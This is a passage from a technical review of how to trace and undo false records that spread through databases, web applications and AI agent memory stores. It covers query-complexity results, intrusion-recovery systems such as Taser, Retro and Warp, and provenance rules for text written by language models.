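Buneman, Khanna and Tan showed in 2002 that the difficulty of finding the fewest source deletions depends on the operations in the query. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2020) summarises their results:

| Operations in the query | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting rows, dropping columns, merging tables | polynomial time | each derivation uses one source row, so every such row has to go |
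| Selecting rows, joining tables | polynomial time | the answer has one derivation, so deleting any one of its rows is enough |
| Dropping columns and joining tables | NP-hard | the answer can have many derivations, and the operator must break each of them with as few rows as possible |
| Joining and merging tables | NP-hard | the same |

No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every large input. Avoiding view side effects can be just as hard. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases, Datalog Abduction and View-Updates* (2016) cites another theorem from the 2002 paper, about conjunctive queries, which select rows, join tables and drop columns. For these queries, deciding whether some deletion removes the wrong answer without removing any other answers is NP-complete.

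Later work separated easy queries from hard ones more finely, using the query's structure instead of its list of operations. For view side effects, Kimelfeld, Vondrák and Williams found that the easy conjunctive queries are the "head dominated" ones, at least when no table appears twice. Roughly, whenever a query joins tables through columns that it then drops, one table must contain all the output columns that the joined group supplies. The query about authors and topics fails this test because it drops the journal's name and neither table has both the author and the topic. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) reports that result and gives a similar test for source side effects, where the hard queries contain a "triad", which is three tables where each pair has a connection that avoids the columns of the third. An example is a query that matches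 suppliers to parts, parts to factories and factories back to suppliers.

When rules can be circular, even the simpler question of whether a row is a cause of an answer is hard. Bertossi and Salimi call a row a cause if removing it, perhaps after some other deletions, makes the answer disappear. They prove that this decision is NP-complete for Datalog queries, which can contain circular rules, but not for conjunctive queries.

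These are worst-case results, and when a wrong answer has only a few derivations, it is easy to try every option. The larger problem for repair is that the least damaging deletion may be the wrong one. Both options for r4 delete one row, so their source side effects are equal. Deleting r1 also removes the supplier card r7, but deleting r5 removes nothing else from the three lists that the queries produce. The smallest view side effect therefore comes from deleting r5, the true contract record, and keeping r1, the false report. More generally, this measure favors keeping widely used records, but a widely used false record is the kind that an operator most needs to remove.

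Bertossi and Salimi let an operator rule out some deletions by marking each row as open to question or taken as given. If someone has checked r5 against the signed contract, r1 is the only remaining candidate for deletion. Without such knowledge, the calculation is better used to list suspect rows for a person to check.

### Should a record go when its support goes?

All the forward methods assume that a record should be withdrawn when it loses its support. But r4 could still be true for another reason, such as the manufacturer forgetting to renew contract C12 without anyone recording it. The instruction in r3 still has the support of r2, but if the Leeds branch has since reopened, it is now wrong even though its provenance is intact.

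Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the same question about beliefs. On the foundations view, one should hold a derived belief only while a non-circular argument supports it, so r4 must be withdrawn. On the coherence view, a belief's origins do not matter as long as it fits with the others, and one should give up as few beliefs as possible when something changes. Doyle's 1992 paper reports objections to the foundations view from two coherence theorists, Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors. Harman argued that a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to stop. Gärdenfors argued that tracking where beliefs come from is "intellectually extremely costly" and has little benefit, because people rarely withdraw a justification. Both cited experiments in which people kept their beliefs after the original evidence had been completely discredited.

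Gärdenfors also argued that a reasoner can often do without recorded reasons by ranking its beliefs by how reluctantly it would give them up. In his example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then stops believing that it is raining. A suitable ranking makes them give up the belief about the hat too if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, while a different ranking keeps that belief if he wears the hat in any weather.

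Doyle, whose program was a main target of the criticism, replied that a useful program need not copy human habits. He also calculated that updating beliefs from simple reasons takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs. The ranking method can take exponential time even if the ranking never changes. If the ranking replaces recorded reasons, someone also has to update it whenever the reasons change.

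The coherence view has two weaknesses for repairing a knowledge base. First, Gärdenfors's point that justifications rarely fail is reasonable for a whole store in ordinary use, but a repair begins because one has failed, and it concerns only the records downstream of that failure. Second, a rule of keeping records until something contradicts them works badly when nobody writes down the opposite. No record in the Norda store states that C12 is still in force, because people don't usually record that a contract hasn't lapsed. The rule would therefore leave r4 in use, along with n1 and n2, which agree with each other.

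The best argument for keeping unsupported records is that their provenance may be incomplete, as when an agent cites only one of two good reasons. If hundreds of records cite the root fault, many could be true. Doyle suggested combining the two views by giving a belief an extra reason that supports it unless someone directly challenges it. An operator could attach such a reason to records that a person has checked, but not to conclusions that an agent drew by itself. Attaching it to every record would bring back the problem with r4.

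Quarantine limits the harm from wrongly keeping or wrongly withdrawing a record. While r4 is in quarantine, no agent can cancel another order because of it, and someone can look up the contract and restore r4 if C12 has lapsed. But the gap r4 leaves can mislead agents. De Kleer stresses the difference between not believing something and believing its opposite, and a plain list of lapsed contracts doesn't record that difference. An agent that doesn't find C12 on the list will probably conclude that the contract is in force, which nobody has checked either. It is safer to keep an entry for C12 with the status "unknown" until someone checks the contract.

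## How did databases, web applications and wikis undo selected past writes?

All the repair procedures described so far need a lineage graph. Ordinary databases and web servers don't keep one, so repair systems for them had to reconstruct it from logs of past activity. The simplest reconstructions treat everything a program read as a possible cause of everything it later wrote, so repairs based on them also undo many correct writes. Most later progress has come from finding ways to undo fewer correct writes.

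### Four transactions in a database

A database can easily cancel a transaction that is still running. Once the transaction commits, its changes become permanent and other transactions start to use them. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) describes how to remove a committed transaction and the damage that has spread from it. The method needs a record of what each transaction read, in addition to the log of writes that a database already keeps to recover from crashes.

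Suppose the manufacturer's database ran four transactions in a row, and T1 was the bad one.

| Transaction | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (bad) | Norda's status: active | Norda's status: closed |
| T2 | Norda's old phone number | Norda's new phone number |
| T3 | Norda's status: closed; contract C12: in force; contract C13's end date | C12: lapsed; C13's end date, corrected |
| T4 | C12: lapsed; order with Norda: open | order with Norda: cancelled |

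One transaction "reads from" another if it reads a value that the other was the last to write. In this history T3 reads from T1, and T4 reads from T3. The repair then takes three steps:

1. Mark T1 as bad.
2. Go forward through the log and mark every transaction that reads from a marked one. This marks T3 and then T4, but not T2.
3. Find every value that a marked transaction was the last to write, and restore the most recent value from before the damage or from an unmarked transaction.

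The repair returns Norda's status to active, C12 to in force and the order to open, but only in the manufacturer's own records. The new phone number stays. If someone had replaced the status with the official register's version without using the old value before T3 ran, T3 would have read a good value and the damage would have spread no further. The repair would then have left the register's version in place.

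The repair also undoes a good change. T3 corrected the end date of C13, which is unrelated to Norda's status, but the log doesn't record which of T3's reads led to which of its writes. The method therefore undoes the whole transaction and restores the old date. Other researchers have proposed rerunning only the affected operations inside a transaction, which would keep the correction.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) takes the opposite course. Its method undoes a transaction whose results others have already read, but leaves the effects of those later transactions intact. This works well for a bank that reverses a mistaken deposit by debiting the same amount, because the customer's other payments can stand. But it works badly for false facts, since compensating for T1 alone would set Norda's status back to active and leave C12 marked as lapsed.

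### Taser and the spread of suspicion

An intruder on a server can change any file, not just rows in a database. In *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) extended selective undo to a whole Linux machine. Taser logs when programs start other programs, read or write files, and use the network. An administrator gives it a sign of the attack, such as a strange file, and Taser traces the log backwards to possible sources. The administrator chooses among these, and Taser then follows the log forwards, marking as suspect any program that reads a suspect file and any file that program writes afterwards.

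Goel and colleagues ran a photo-album website with simulated visitors for a week and staged four attacks and two administrator mistakes. Correctly repairing each incident took between 3 and 739 changes. The table compares Taser with an ideal snapshot taken just before each incident.

| | Repair after one day | Repair after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes lost with the snapshot | 633–1,877 | 2,557–5,338 |
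| Good changes lost with Taser | 0–11 | 0–11 |
| Bad changes missed by Taser | 0–2 | 0–2 |

The Taser results depended on manual tuning. In one attack, the intruder added an account to the machine's password file. Every later login reads that file, so Taser at first treated all later sessions as suspect. Goel and colleagues put the file on a white list so that Taser would no longer treat a session as suspect just for reading it. Two days after the break-in, the intruder logged in again with the new account and stored two more illegal pictures. Two of the three policies tested missed those pictures because the password file was on the white list.

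The policies differ in which kinds of reading spread suspicion, and none was best in every case. In another attack, an intruder made a professor's grades file writable, one student altered it, and a second student copied the altered file and created two unrelated files. The strictest policy removed all three of the second student's files, the loosest kept all three, and only the middle policy correctly removed the copy and kept the unrelated files. Goel and colleagues recommend running several policies and having a person check the items on which the policies disagree, which were few in these tests.

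The number of changes wrongly undone also depends on how finely the log divides a program's work. The web server used long-running processes that each handled many visitors. When Taser treated everything a process did as one activity, the strictest policy wrongly undid 415 changes after a day and 701 after a week. When Taser treated each visitor's connection as a separate activity, the policy wrongly undid 11 changes in both cases.

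### Retro and rerunning only what changed

Taser can keep or undo what a program wrote, but it can't work out what the program would have written without the attack. Retro can, because it runs the program again. In 2010 Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, gave an example in which an attacker called Eve adds an account for herself to the password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Retro repairs this as follows:

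1. It restores the password file from before Eve's change and cancels that change.
2. It reruns the command that added Alice, since that command also wrote to the file.
3. It reruns the small function that looked up Alice's entry when she logged in.
4. The function returns the same entry as before, so Retro leaves the rest of her session alone.

The last step keeps a repair small. A changed input matters only if it changes something that the next step uses. In a fuller version of this attack, Retro had to repair 58 processes and 75 files. Without the comparison, it would have had to repair 513 processes and 300 files.

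Kim and colleagues tested Retro on two attacks recorded on a decoy server, two that they designed to be difficult, and the six incidents from the Taser experiments. Retro repaired all ten without losing good changes or missing bad ones. A person had to step in for five of the ten, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives the number as four. Usually the person had to confirm that Retro could ignore a network session, often the attacker's own.

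The hardest case was an attack that replaced the login program itself. Every later login had used the bad program, so comparing inputs saved no work, and Retro had to repair 530 processes. It couldn't rerun the logins because each one negotiates new encryption keys with a remote computer. Retro instead prompted the administrator to have the sessions redone by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede would be impractical on a real system.

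Even a harmless difference can make a repair spread. With Eve's account gone, rerunning the command that added Alice would have given Alice a different user number. Retro would then have had to rerun Alice's entire session, although nothing about it was wrong. Kim and colleagues avoided this with a rule that tries the old number first.

### Warp and fixing the past code

Retro needs someone to find the attack first. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a system that removes that requirement for attacks that exploit a bug in a website's code. Warp needs only the corrected code. It finds every past page request that loaded the faulty file and reruns those requests with the correction in place. It goes no further with a request unless the rerun behaves differently from the original, in which case it rolls back the affected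 database rows, applies the new result and reruns whatever depended on the old one.

This would help the manufacturer if r1 came from an ordinary import program that misread "Leeds branch closed" as "closed". A programmer who fixed the program could start the repair without knowing that r1 existed, and the repair would also correct the records of any other suppliers that the program had misread.

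Warp works out dependencies from the conditions in database queries. For example, a query that fetches a wiki page by its title can be affected only by rows with that title. If Warp can't determine which rows a query might have read, it treats the query as having read the whole table. Warp also keeps every past version of each row, so it can rerun an old query on the data as it stood at the time. To reduce accidental differences, it records the times and random numbers that the code used and supplies them again when it reruns the code.

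Some attacks run a malicious script in a visitor's browser, and the server can't distinguish the script's edits from the visitor's. Warp therefore uses a browser extension to record what each visitor types and clicks. During a repair, it opens the corrected page in a copy of the browser and repeats those actions. The script is no longer on the page, so its edits disappear while the visitor's remain.

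Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, with 100 simulated users in each test. The tests covered five attacks and one mistake with access permissions. Warp repaired all six incidents but left four users with a conflict to resolve. Three had been tricked into making unintended edits, and the fourth had edited pages that the permissions mistake had opened to her.

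Chandra and colleagues also compared Warp with an earlier system by Akkuş and Goel, which traces suspect data through web applications much as Taser does through files. On four bugs that had corrupted data, the earlier system wrongly flagged 82 to 119 items per bug, or up to 10 if an administrator first listed tables to ignore, while Warp wrongly flagged none.

If an attacker steals a password and uses it elsewhere, Warp can't identify the attacker's later edits by correcting the code. The user has to say which browsers were theirs.

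### Aire and repair across services

Warp repairs only one website, but web services often pass data to each other automatically. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presents Aire, a system that extends repair across services. No single administrator controls all the services, and some may be offline when a repair begins. In Aire, each service repairs its own data and sends the others messages identifying which of its past requests or replies were wrong. Messages to an offline service wait until it returns, so some services may be repaired before others. Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, including one modelled on a flaw in Facebook's login system.

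Aire is the closest of the four systems to a setting where several companies' agents read each other's records. It also needs the most cooperation, because a service that doesn't run Aire or ignores its messages keeps the bad data.

*Sanare Pluggable Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* describes a later system that avoids some of the work of adapting each application. It uses machine learning to match each web request with the operations that the request caused. In tests on WordPress, GitLab and ownCloud, fewer than one in 40 of its matches were wrong, and it missed fewer than one in 40 of the real ones (precision and recall above 97.5%). A missed match could leave a bad write in place, and a wrong match could undo a good write.

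### What the logs and repairs cost

All of these systems pay for repair in advance by logging ordinary activity.

| System | Cost in normal use | Log storage |
|---|---|---|
| Taser | 0.6% when compiling Linux; 7.4% lower throughput on a busy web server | 1.9 GB a day for the photo site; 8–11 GB a day, compressed, under heavy load |
| Retro | 35% more time on a conference submission site; 89–127% more under extreme loads | 4 GB a day; 100–150 GB a day under extreme loads |
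| Warp | 24–27% lower throughput on MediaWiki | 2–3.2 GB a day at full load |
| Aire | 19–30% more processor time on a question-and-answer site | 6–9 KB per request |

Retro's 35% measures extra time per request rather than lost throughput. Throughput fell 26% in the same test, so Retro and Warp slow a realistic website by about the same amount. Much of Retro's slowdown disappears if the machine has a spare processor core for logging.

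Repair time depends mostly on how much the system has to examine or rerun. Taser examines every operation logged since the attack, so repair took about five minutes when the attack was a day old and about an hour when it was a week old. Warp looks up only the affected parts of its log. In a test with 5,000 users, it repaired one attack in 48 seconds by rerunning 14 of about 50,000 page visits. The original activity had taken nearly two and a half hours of processor time. For two other attacks, tested with 100 users, Warp had to rerun every page visit, and each repair took almost half an hour, roughly ten times as long as the original activity.

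This overhead is low enough for a company wiki. But the repairs can only be as accurate as the logs, and all four systems work only if an attacker cannot alter those logs.

### Restoring versions and undoing batches

Many products offer a simpler undo that doesn't follow dependencies. Delta Lake, a storage format for large tables, can restore a table to an earlier version or date. This removes all later changes from the live table, including the good ones. The restore creates a new version instead of erasing the later versions, so an operator can still retrieve good rows from them until a clean-up deletes the old files.

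Some data-management products keep a separate history for each customer or supplier record and can return one record to an earlier state without changing the others. However, the operator has to know which records to revert.

Wikidata, a free database of facts that anyone can edit, has a tool called EditGroups that lets editors inspect a batch of edits and undo the whole batch together. People often use programs such as OpenRefine and QuickStatements to make thousands of Wikidata edits at a time. These programs put a shared identifier in the summary of each edit, which EditGroups uses to collect the edits into a batch.

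Undoing a whole batch works well when the same mistake affects all of it, such as when someone imports a spreadsheet with its columns in the wrong order. It would not suit run 17, because most of that run's notes were correct. EditGroups also doesn't look for edits that other people or programs based on the batch. Still, a shared identifier takes almost no work to add, and it lets a reviewer see everything a faulty run wrote, even if they undo only part of it.

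### When someone has edited the record since

A bad edit is harder to repair when a good edit to the same record follows it. On Norda's supplier card, r7, an agent changed the status to "closed", and a person later corrected the phone number. An operator can try to reverse only the agent's change on the current card, rather than return the whole card to an earlier version. This restores the status and keeps the corrected phone number.

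Whether a system can undo selected writes depends on how finely its store separates one change from another. Taser treats a file's contents as a single object, so it replays good changes only up to the first bad one and leaves any later changes to the same file for a person to resolve. In its database test, Taser restored the state from just before the attacker's changes but could not recover the legitimate entries that customers added afterwards. Retro handled a similar case by restoring the database and rerunning the script that had made the later entries.

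Chandra and colleagues measured how much text merging helps Warp repair a wiki after an attack. Eight users visited a page with a malicious script that altered their wiki pages, and then edited those pages themselves. When the script had only added text, Warp could reapply every user's edits to the clean page, but with merging turned off, all eight users had a conflict. When the script had overwritten the whole page, all eight had a conflict even with merging, because their edits made no sense without the attacker's text.

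Wikidata's software, a version of MediaWiki, also does not automatically undo an edit if later edits conflict with it. A batch undo can therefore leave some bad edits in place, possibly the ones that other people have worked on most.

The right repair depends on what the later editor did and why. There are at least four possibilities for r7:

| Later edit to the card | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
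| A person corrects the phone number | Restore the status and keep the new number |
| A person replaces "closed" with "trading" from the official register | Leave the new status alone |
| A person changes "closed" to "closed since March" | Withdraw the status and ask the person where the date came from |
| A person deletes the card because Norda has closed | Recover the card for review |

The second and third edits both change the status after the agent did, so a version history alone can't distinguish them. The operator needs to know whether the person relied on the false status or replaced it based on independent evidence.

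For deletions like the fourth one, Taser recovers the file under a name ending in ".removed" so that someone can inspect it. In one test, an administrator installed a program in the wrong place, and the installer created a folder in which the administrator later saved a useful plug-in. With the looser policies, Taser kept the plug-in and renamed the folder to show that it should not exist. This form of quarantine avoids having to guess whether someone still wants the file.

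### What changes when a language model does the writing

Database transactions usually read only a few values. In the example, T3 read three, and the repair still lost a good correction. An agent may have dozens of records in its context, plus everything from earlier in the session. If everything it writes after reading r1 counts as dependent on r1, repairing that one bad record can undo the rest of a long session. Taser had the same problem with its long-running web processes and solved it by separating visitors' connections. An agent could similarly start with an empty context for each supplier, so that a false page about Norda could not influence its notes on other suppliers. But that wouldn't help with the weekly digest r6, which is meant to combine many records.

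Retro and Warp also rely on repeated steps giving the same result for the same inputs. They reuse the logged result where the inputs haven't changed, and a system for agents could do this too. But once a step has to run again, the model may word its output differently, and an exact comparison would then treat every record based on the old wording as changed. Alice's user number caused the same kind of problem, but writing a special rule for each case is not practical for free text.

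Warp saves computation by using the conditions written in each query to determine which records could affect the result. An agent more often searches by similarity of meaning and receives, say, the ten closest records. Such a search has no condition that shows in advance which records could have affected the list, and withdrawing r1 may let another record into it. The repair system can rerun the search on the cleaned store and compare the two lists, which takes much less computation than rerunning the model. If the lists differ, though, the comparison doesn't show whether the model used the record that changed. The agent may also have taken the false claim from earlier in the conversation, without any search.

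Finally, Warp can repeat what users typed because most of their edits still make sense on a corrected page, but people's messages to an agent often respond to what it has just told them. Suppose an agent reports that Norda has closed, and a buyer answers, "Then cancel the order." After the repair, the agent would report that Norda is trading, and the buyer's answer would no longer make sense. Warp would return this to the user as a conflict, but in a long conversation almost every later message could depend on the first wrong answer.

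## What must be recorded when a model writes a record, and what gets lost?

Warp could work out most dependencies from a website's queries, but an agent that writes free text leaves no query to analyze. The program that runs the agent therefore has to save each record's provenance when it stores the record. Because this program assembles the model's prompt, it can record what the model read, but not which parts of the prompt the model used.

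### Seven fields

The repairs described so far need seven fields. Two are hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a text. If the text changes, so does its hash.

| Field | Use in a repair | Closest term in the PROV standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Distinguish an agent's edit to r7 from a person's | agent |
| Run | List everything else that run 17 wrote, so that someone can check it | activity |
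| Time | See whether a record predates the change that made a fact outdated | time of generation |
| Parents | Get from r1 to r4, r6 and r7 | "used" or "was derived from" |
| Source hash | Recognise the false page if another run reads it again | an added attribute of the source |
| Context hash | Check that a saved prompt is the one the model saw before replaying it | an added attribute of the prompt |
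| Previous version | Reverse the agent's edit to r7 and keep the new phone number | revision |

A hash can confirm that two texts are identical, but it can't recover a lost one. If the false page about Norda changes tomorrow, its old hash shows only that the page changed. A store that may need to replay a step therefore has to keep copies of its sources and prompts as well. The source hash also won't match near-copies, such as the same false page with a new date at the bottom.

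*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives systems a common vocabulary for exchanging provenance. An entity is a thing, such as a web page or a record. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a run. An agent is anything that bears responsibility, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In these terms, r1, r4 and r5 are entities, and the activity that wrote r4 "used" r1 and r5 and "generated" r4.

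The W3C standard distinguishes use from derivation. In its example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but the finished painting does not derive from it. W3C deliberately does not specify how to decide whether a derivation exists, which is the hardest question for text written by a model.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the vocabulary to AI agents. It has separate entries for the agent, each use of a tool and each call to a model, and it links every model call to its prompt, its response and the model's settings. Once programmers add one line of code to each tool and send model calls through a wrapper, the software captures these links automatically. The test case was a control system being developed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A model chooses how to print each layer,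 and each decision feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread through the whole part. An engineer can use the provenance graph to trace the mistake back to a particular prompt.

Recording each model call separately is also better than recording only the run, for the same reason that Taser did better with visitors' connections than with whole server processes. But the prompt is a single item in the graph, so if it contained r1 to r5, the link from prompt to response doesn't show which of the five affected the digest.

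*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, gives a checklist for each write to memory. It includes the authoring agent, the time, the supporting evidence and the update history, which correspond to writer, time, parents and previous version. It leaves out the run and the two hashes, but adds the type of source, a confidence level and the operation that produced the record, such as summarising or merging. Knowing the operation helps in a repair because a program can correct an exact copy automatically, while a summary needs a closer look.

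A second list in the survey adds the context in which an agent retrieved a record, its later uses, and any conflicts or withdrawals. An operator can find later records by searching for those that list a given record as a parent. But the cancelled order a1 is an action outside the store, so the operator can trace it to r4 only if the agent's log connects the two. None of the seven memory systems that Wang and colleagues compared had a full mechanism for handling conflicting records or for checking a record against its evidence.

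MemLineage, a system that protects agent memory against planted content, comes closer to recording all seven fields. Each record carries its writer, time, parents and both hashes, plus a trust level, a weight for each parent and a digital signature (Ouyang and Hou, 2026, *Memlineage*). The format has no field for the run or the previous version, so listing run 17's other notes or undoing one edit to r7 would require extra data.

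All these formats store parents as a flat list, which doesn't show that r3 needs only one of its two parents. Another field could list each set of parents that is sufficient by itself. For free text, usually only the agent can fill in this field, and it may make mistakes.

### What rewriting destroys

Where-provenance tracks copied values, and why-provenance tracks the steps of a query. When a model rewrites text, there is no query, and there may be no copied value to track.

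| Operation | Example | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "Norda has closed" becomes "The firm is out of business" | No word of the claim is the same, so a search for the original misses it |
| Merging | r1 and r2 become "Norda has closed, including its Leeds branch" | One sentence now has a false half and a true half |
| Summarising | The digest omits a delivery from Norda because r1 made it seem irrelevant | The false record changed the text without leaving any words in it |
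| Embedding | A program turns r1 into a list of numbers | No single number stands for a particular word |

Embedding is the easiest of these to repair. Each embedding comes from one known text, so the program can withdraw the embedding along with its record. The other three are harder because they combine several inputs into one text.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how well specific facts survive this kind of rewriting. They planted 35 extra messages in LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations between two people. One message, for example, gave a new door code and the name of a building manager. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then wrote summaries and lists of facts. The exact code or name reached a derived record for 14 of the 35 messages, and the topic reached one for 22. A text search for the exact details would therefore have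 missed eight of the 22. A model with 7 billion parameters copied exact details from 60 of 71 planted messages, so text search would work better on its records, but it would still miss conclusions such as r4, which repeats nothing from r1.

Another option is to ask the agent which inputs it used. Wang and colleagues treat these self-reports as the weakest kind of provenance, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. They rank self-reports below links that the surrounding software logs as they happen and links that a person or another model infers afterwards.

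A stronger test is to remove one input, run the model again and see whether the record changes. This can go wrong when two inputs, r1 and r2, are each enough for the model to write r3. Removing only one of them leaves r3 unchanged, so testing one input at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Finding the alternatives requires testing combinations of inputs, which soon become too many to try.

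### Two rules for naming parents

Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for deciding which parents to record. Under the sound rule, a record's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote the record, including new messages, the recent conversation and all the records a search returned. Under the attributed rule, the parents are only the inputs that some method identifies as influential. In their experiments, these were the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new record's.

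Under the sound rule, the provenance of the digest r6 lists all of r1 to r5. Under the attributed rule, it lists three of them, possibly omitting r1. In PROV's terms, the sound rule records what the activity used, while the attributed rule is meant to record what the result derives from.

The sound rule has a guarantee that Ameur and colleagues call context confinement. It assumes that the model is a function of its context, its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the random choices involved in generating text, and that the source records are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, the contents of all records outside a source's lineage closure, taken together, are independent of that source's content.

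The proof goes through the records in the order the store received them. Suppose the source is the false web page.

1. The other sources do not depend on the page, by assumption.
2. Take any derived record outside the page's closure. None of its parents can be in the closure, because then the record would be in the closure too.
3. Under the sound rule, these parents are everything the model saw. By the previous steps, none of them depends on the page.
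4. The model's weights and random choices do not depend on the page either, so the new record doesn't.

If an operator withdraws the whole closure, no record left in the store can carry the page's influence, however heavily the model rewrote the text. The closure also covers the digest's omission of the delivery, because r1 was in the context.

The guarantee has three limits:

- **Model weights.** If the model's training data included a report that Norda had closed, the model can write the claim again without reading r1.
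- **Repeated facts.** If a second web page makes the same claim, withdrawing the first page leaves the second page and its descendants in use.
- **Copies outside the store.** Withdrawing r4 does not recall an email that already quoted it.

The software must also have access to the entire context. Ameur and colleagues warn that a tool which reads memory outside the usual framework would bypass the record of parents. A filter can also leave parents out of the record. Suppose a program removes closed suppliers from a list before giving it to a model. Norda is then missing because of the false status in r1, although r1 never entered the context. To keep the guarantee, the program would also have to list as parents the records that the filter read.

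### The price of listing everything

The sound rule withdraws many records that the bad source never affected. If r1 happened to be in the context when Tuesday's run copied r2 from the official register, r2 counts as a descendant of r1. Withdrawing r1's closure then removes r2, the entry that corrects r1. The rule also removes r3 because it treats every parent as necessary, which in how-provenance means multiplying all the inputs together.

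Suppose a derived record has f source inputs, including those it inherits through earlier summaries, and an operator withdraws each source independently with probability p. The record survives only if all f inputs survive, so the probability of losing it is 1 − (1 − p)^f.

At p = 1%, a record with 4 inputs survives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so the store loses about 3.9% of such records. With 130 inputs, the probability is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27.1%, so the store loses about 72.9%. The probability of survival is about 50% at 69 inputs.

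Ameur and colleagues measured almost the same two losses with the larger model on all ten LoCoMo conversations. Withdrawing a random 1% of the messages removed 3.8% of the derived records when the model had written them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it had written them from whole sessions together with earlier summaries.

The close match at 130 inputs is a coincidence, though. The records written from whole sessions had 181.5 source inputs on average, for which the formula gives a loss of 83.9%. But the records vary widely around that average. Early summaries have few inputs and often survive, while late ones inherit hundreds and almost never do. If half of the records had 10 inputs and half had 350, for example, the average would be 180, but the loss would be only 53%. Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each record and averaged the results, which predicts a loss of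 77.2%. This is slightly above the measured 73.0%, which is the mean of only three random draws.

A derived record inherits most of its source inputs from earlier records. In the test with the smaller model on five conversations, each derived record had about 25 direct parents but 167 source inputs. Whenever the model summarised a session, it also saw the three most similar earlier records, and the new record inherited their ancestors. Ameur and colleagues calculated that if the model had seen only the current session, withdrawing 1% of the messages would have removed 18.9% of the derived records instead of 74.8%.

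A repair usually starts from one bad source rather than a random 1% of sources. In the same test, withdrawing a single message removed 58 of the 967 derived records on average and 234 in the worst case. That is a lot to delete for one mistake, especially if most of those records are correct.

The problem also arises in Mem0, a widely used memory system that shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. Under the sound rule, each message therefore becomes a parent of everything the model writes shortly afterwards. In a small trial with six user messages, withdrawing two left 1 of 11 memories. In a longer trial with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories remained after the withdrawals.

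### Writing from smaller contexts

The number of inputs is the only part of the formula a designer can control. Ameur and colleagues had the smaller model rewrite two of the conversations from windows of different sizes, without showing it any earlier records.

| Text in view for each write | Average source inputs | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Measured loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
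| 2 messages | 2.0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 33.0% |
| 8 messages | 7.0 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 51.7% |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 66.8% |
| A whole session and earlier summaries | 126.2 | 67.3% | 64.4% | 100% |

Small windows reduce the loss without weakening the guarantee, since the sound rule still lists everything the model saw. They also produced better answers. Using the larger model, Ameur and colleagues asked questions about all ten conversations and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the correct one. Before any withdrawals, records from four-message windows scored 31.8 and records from whole sessions scored 27.8. After 1% of the messages were withdrawn, the scores were 30.7 and 13.8, counting only questions whose evidence was still in the store.

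The benchmark probably favours small windows, because many of its questions concern details that appear in a few messages. A company's knowledge base also needs records that combine many sources, such as a weekly digest, which has to cover more than four messages. An agent that reads r1 and r2 in separate windows can't notice that they contradict each other. Small windows also require more model calls, 214 instead of 38 for the two conversations, though each call is shorter.

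The model could write a separate paragraph of the digest for each supplier, starting from a fresh context each time, and an ordinary program could then join the paragraphs. The program can track where each paragraph came from, so a repair could replace the one about Norda and leave the rest. This would not work for a sentence that compares all the suppliers, because that sentence depends on all of them.

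Operating-system researchers call this problem dependency explosion. Taser had it with long-running web server processes. Dividing the work into smaller units worked there, and small writing contexts apply the same remedy. This is easier with a model than with a server process, because the surrounding program can control exactly what goes into each context.

### The price of leaving parents out

The attributed rule keeps far more of the store, but it can miss real influence. Ameur and colleagues tested both rules by withdrawing the planted messages and looking for traces of them in what remained.

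| Test | Sound rule | Attributed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed when withdrawing 35 planted messages (smaller model) | 526 | 56 |
| Derived records lost when withdrawing a random 1% of messages (smaller model) | 74.8% | 19.4% |
| Planted messages that left a trace (smaller model) | 0 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Planted messages that left a trace (larger model, whole sessions) | 0 of 71 | 13 of 71 |
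| Planted messages that left a trace (larger model, four-message windows) | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

The traces left under the attributed rule mentioned the topic of a planted message, such as a door code, but not the exact details. With the smaller model, traces remained when the model had merged a planted message into a summary and that message was not among the three closest items. The larger model left traces of 18% of the planted messages when it wrote from whole sessions. It left none when it wrote from windows of four messages, probably because the three named parents covered most of the roughly four items in context. Small contexts therefore help under either rule.

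Choosing the three closest embeddings is a deliberately simple method. Ouyang and Hou describe three others that each give every candidate parent a weight between 0 and 1.

| Method | How it sets the weight | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 for every record in the search results or tool output the model saw | Marks many records that had no influence |
| Model as judge | A second model scores how much each candidate influenced the new text | Needs an extra model call for each write and can misjudge |
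| Attention | Adds up the internal numbers that control how strongly earlier words affect later ones | Needs access to the model's internals |

The coarse method is close to the sound rule but not always identical, because by default the software takes its candidates only from the agent's most recent search. A record from an earlier search may still be in the model's context without being a candidate.

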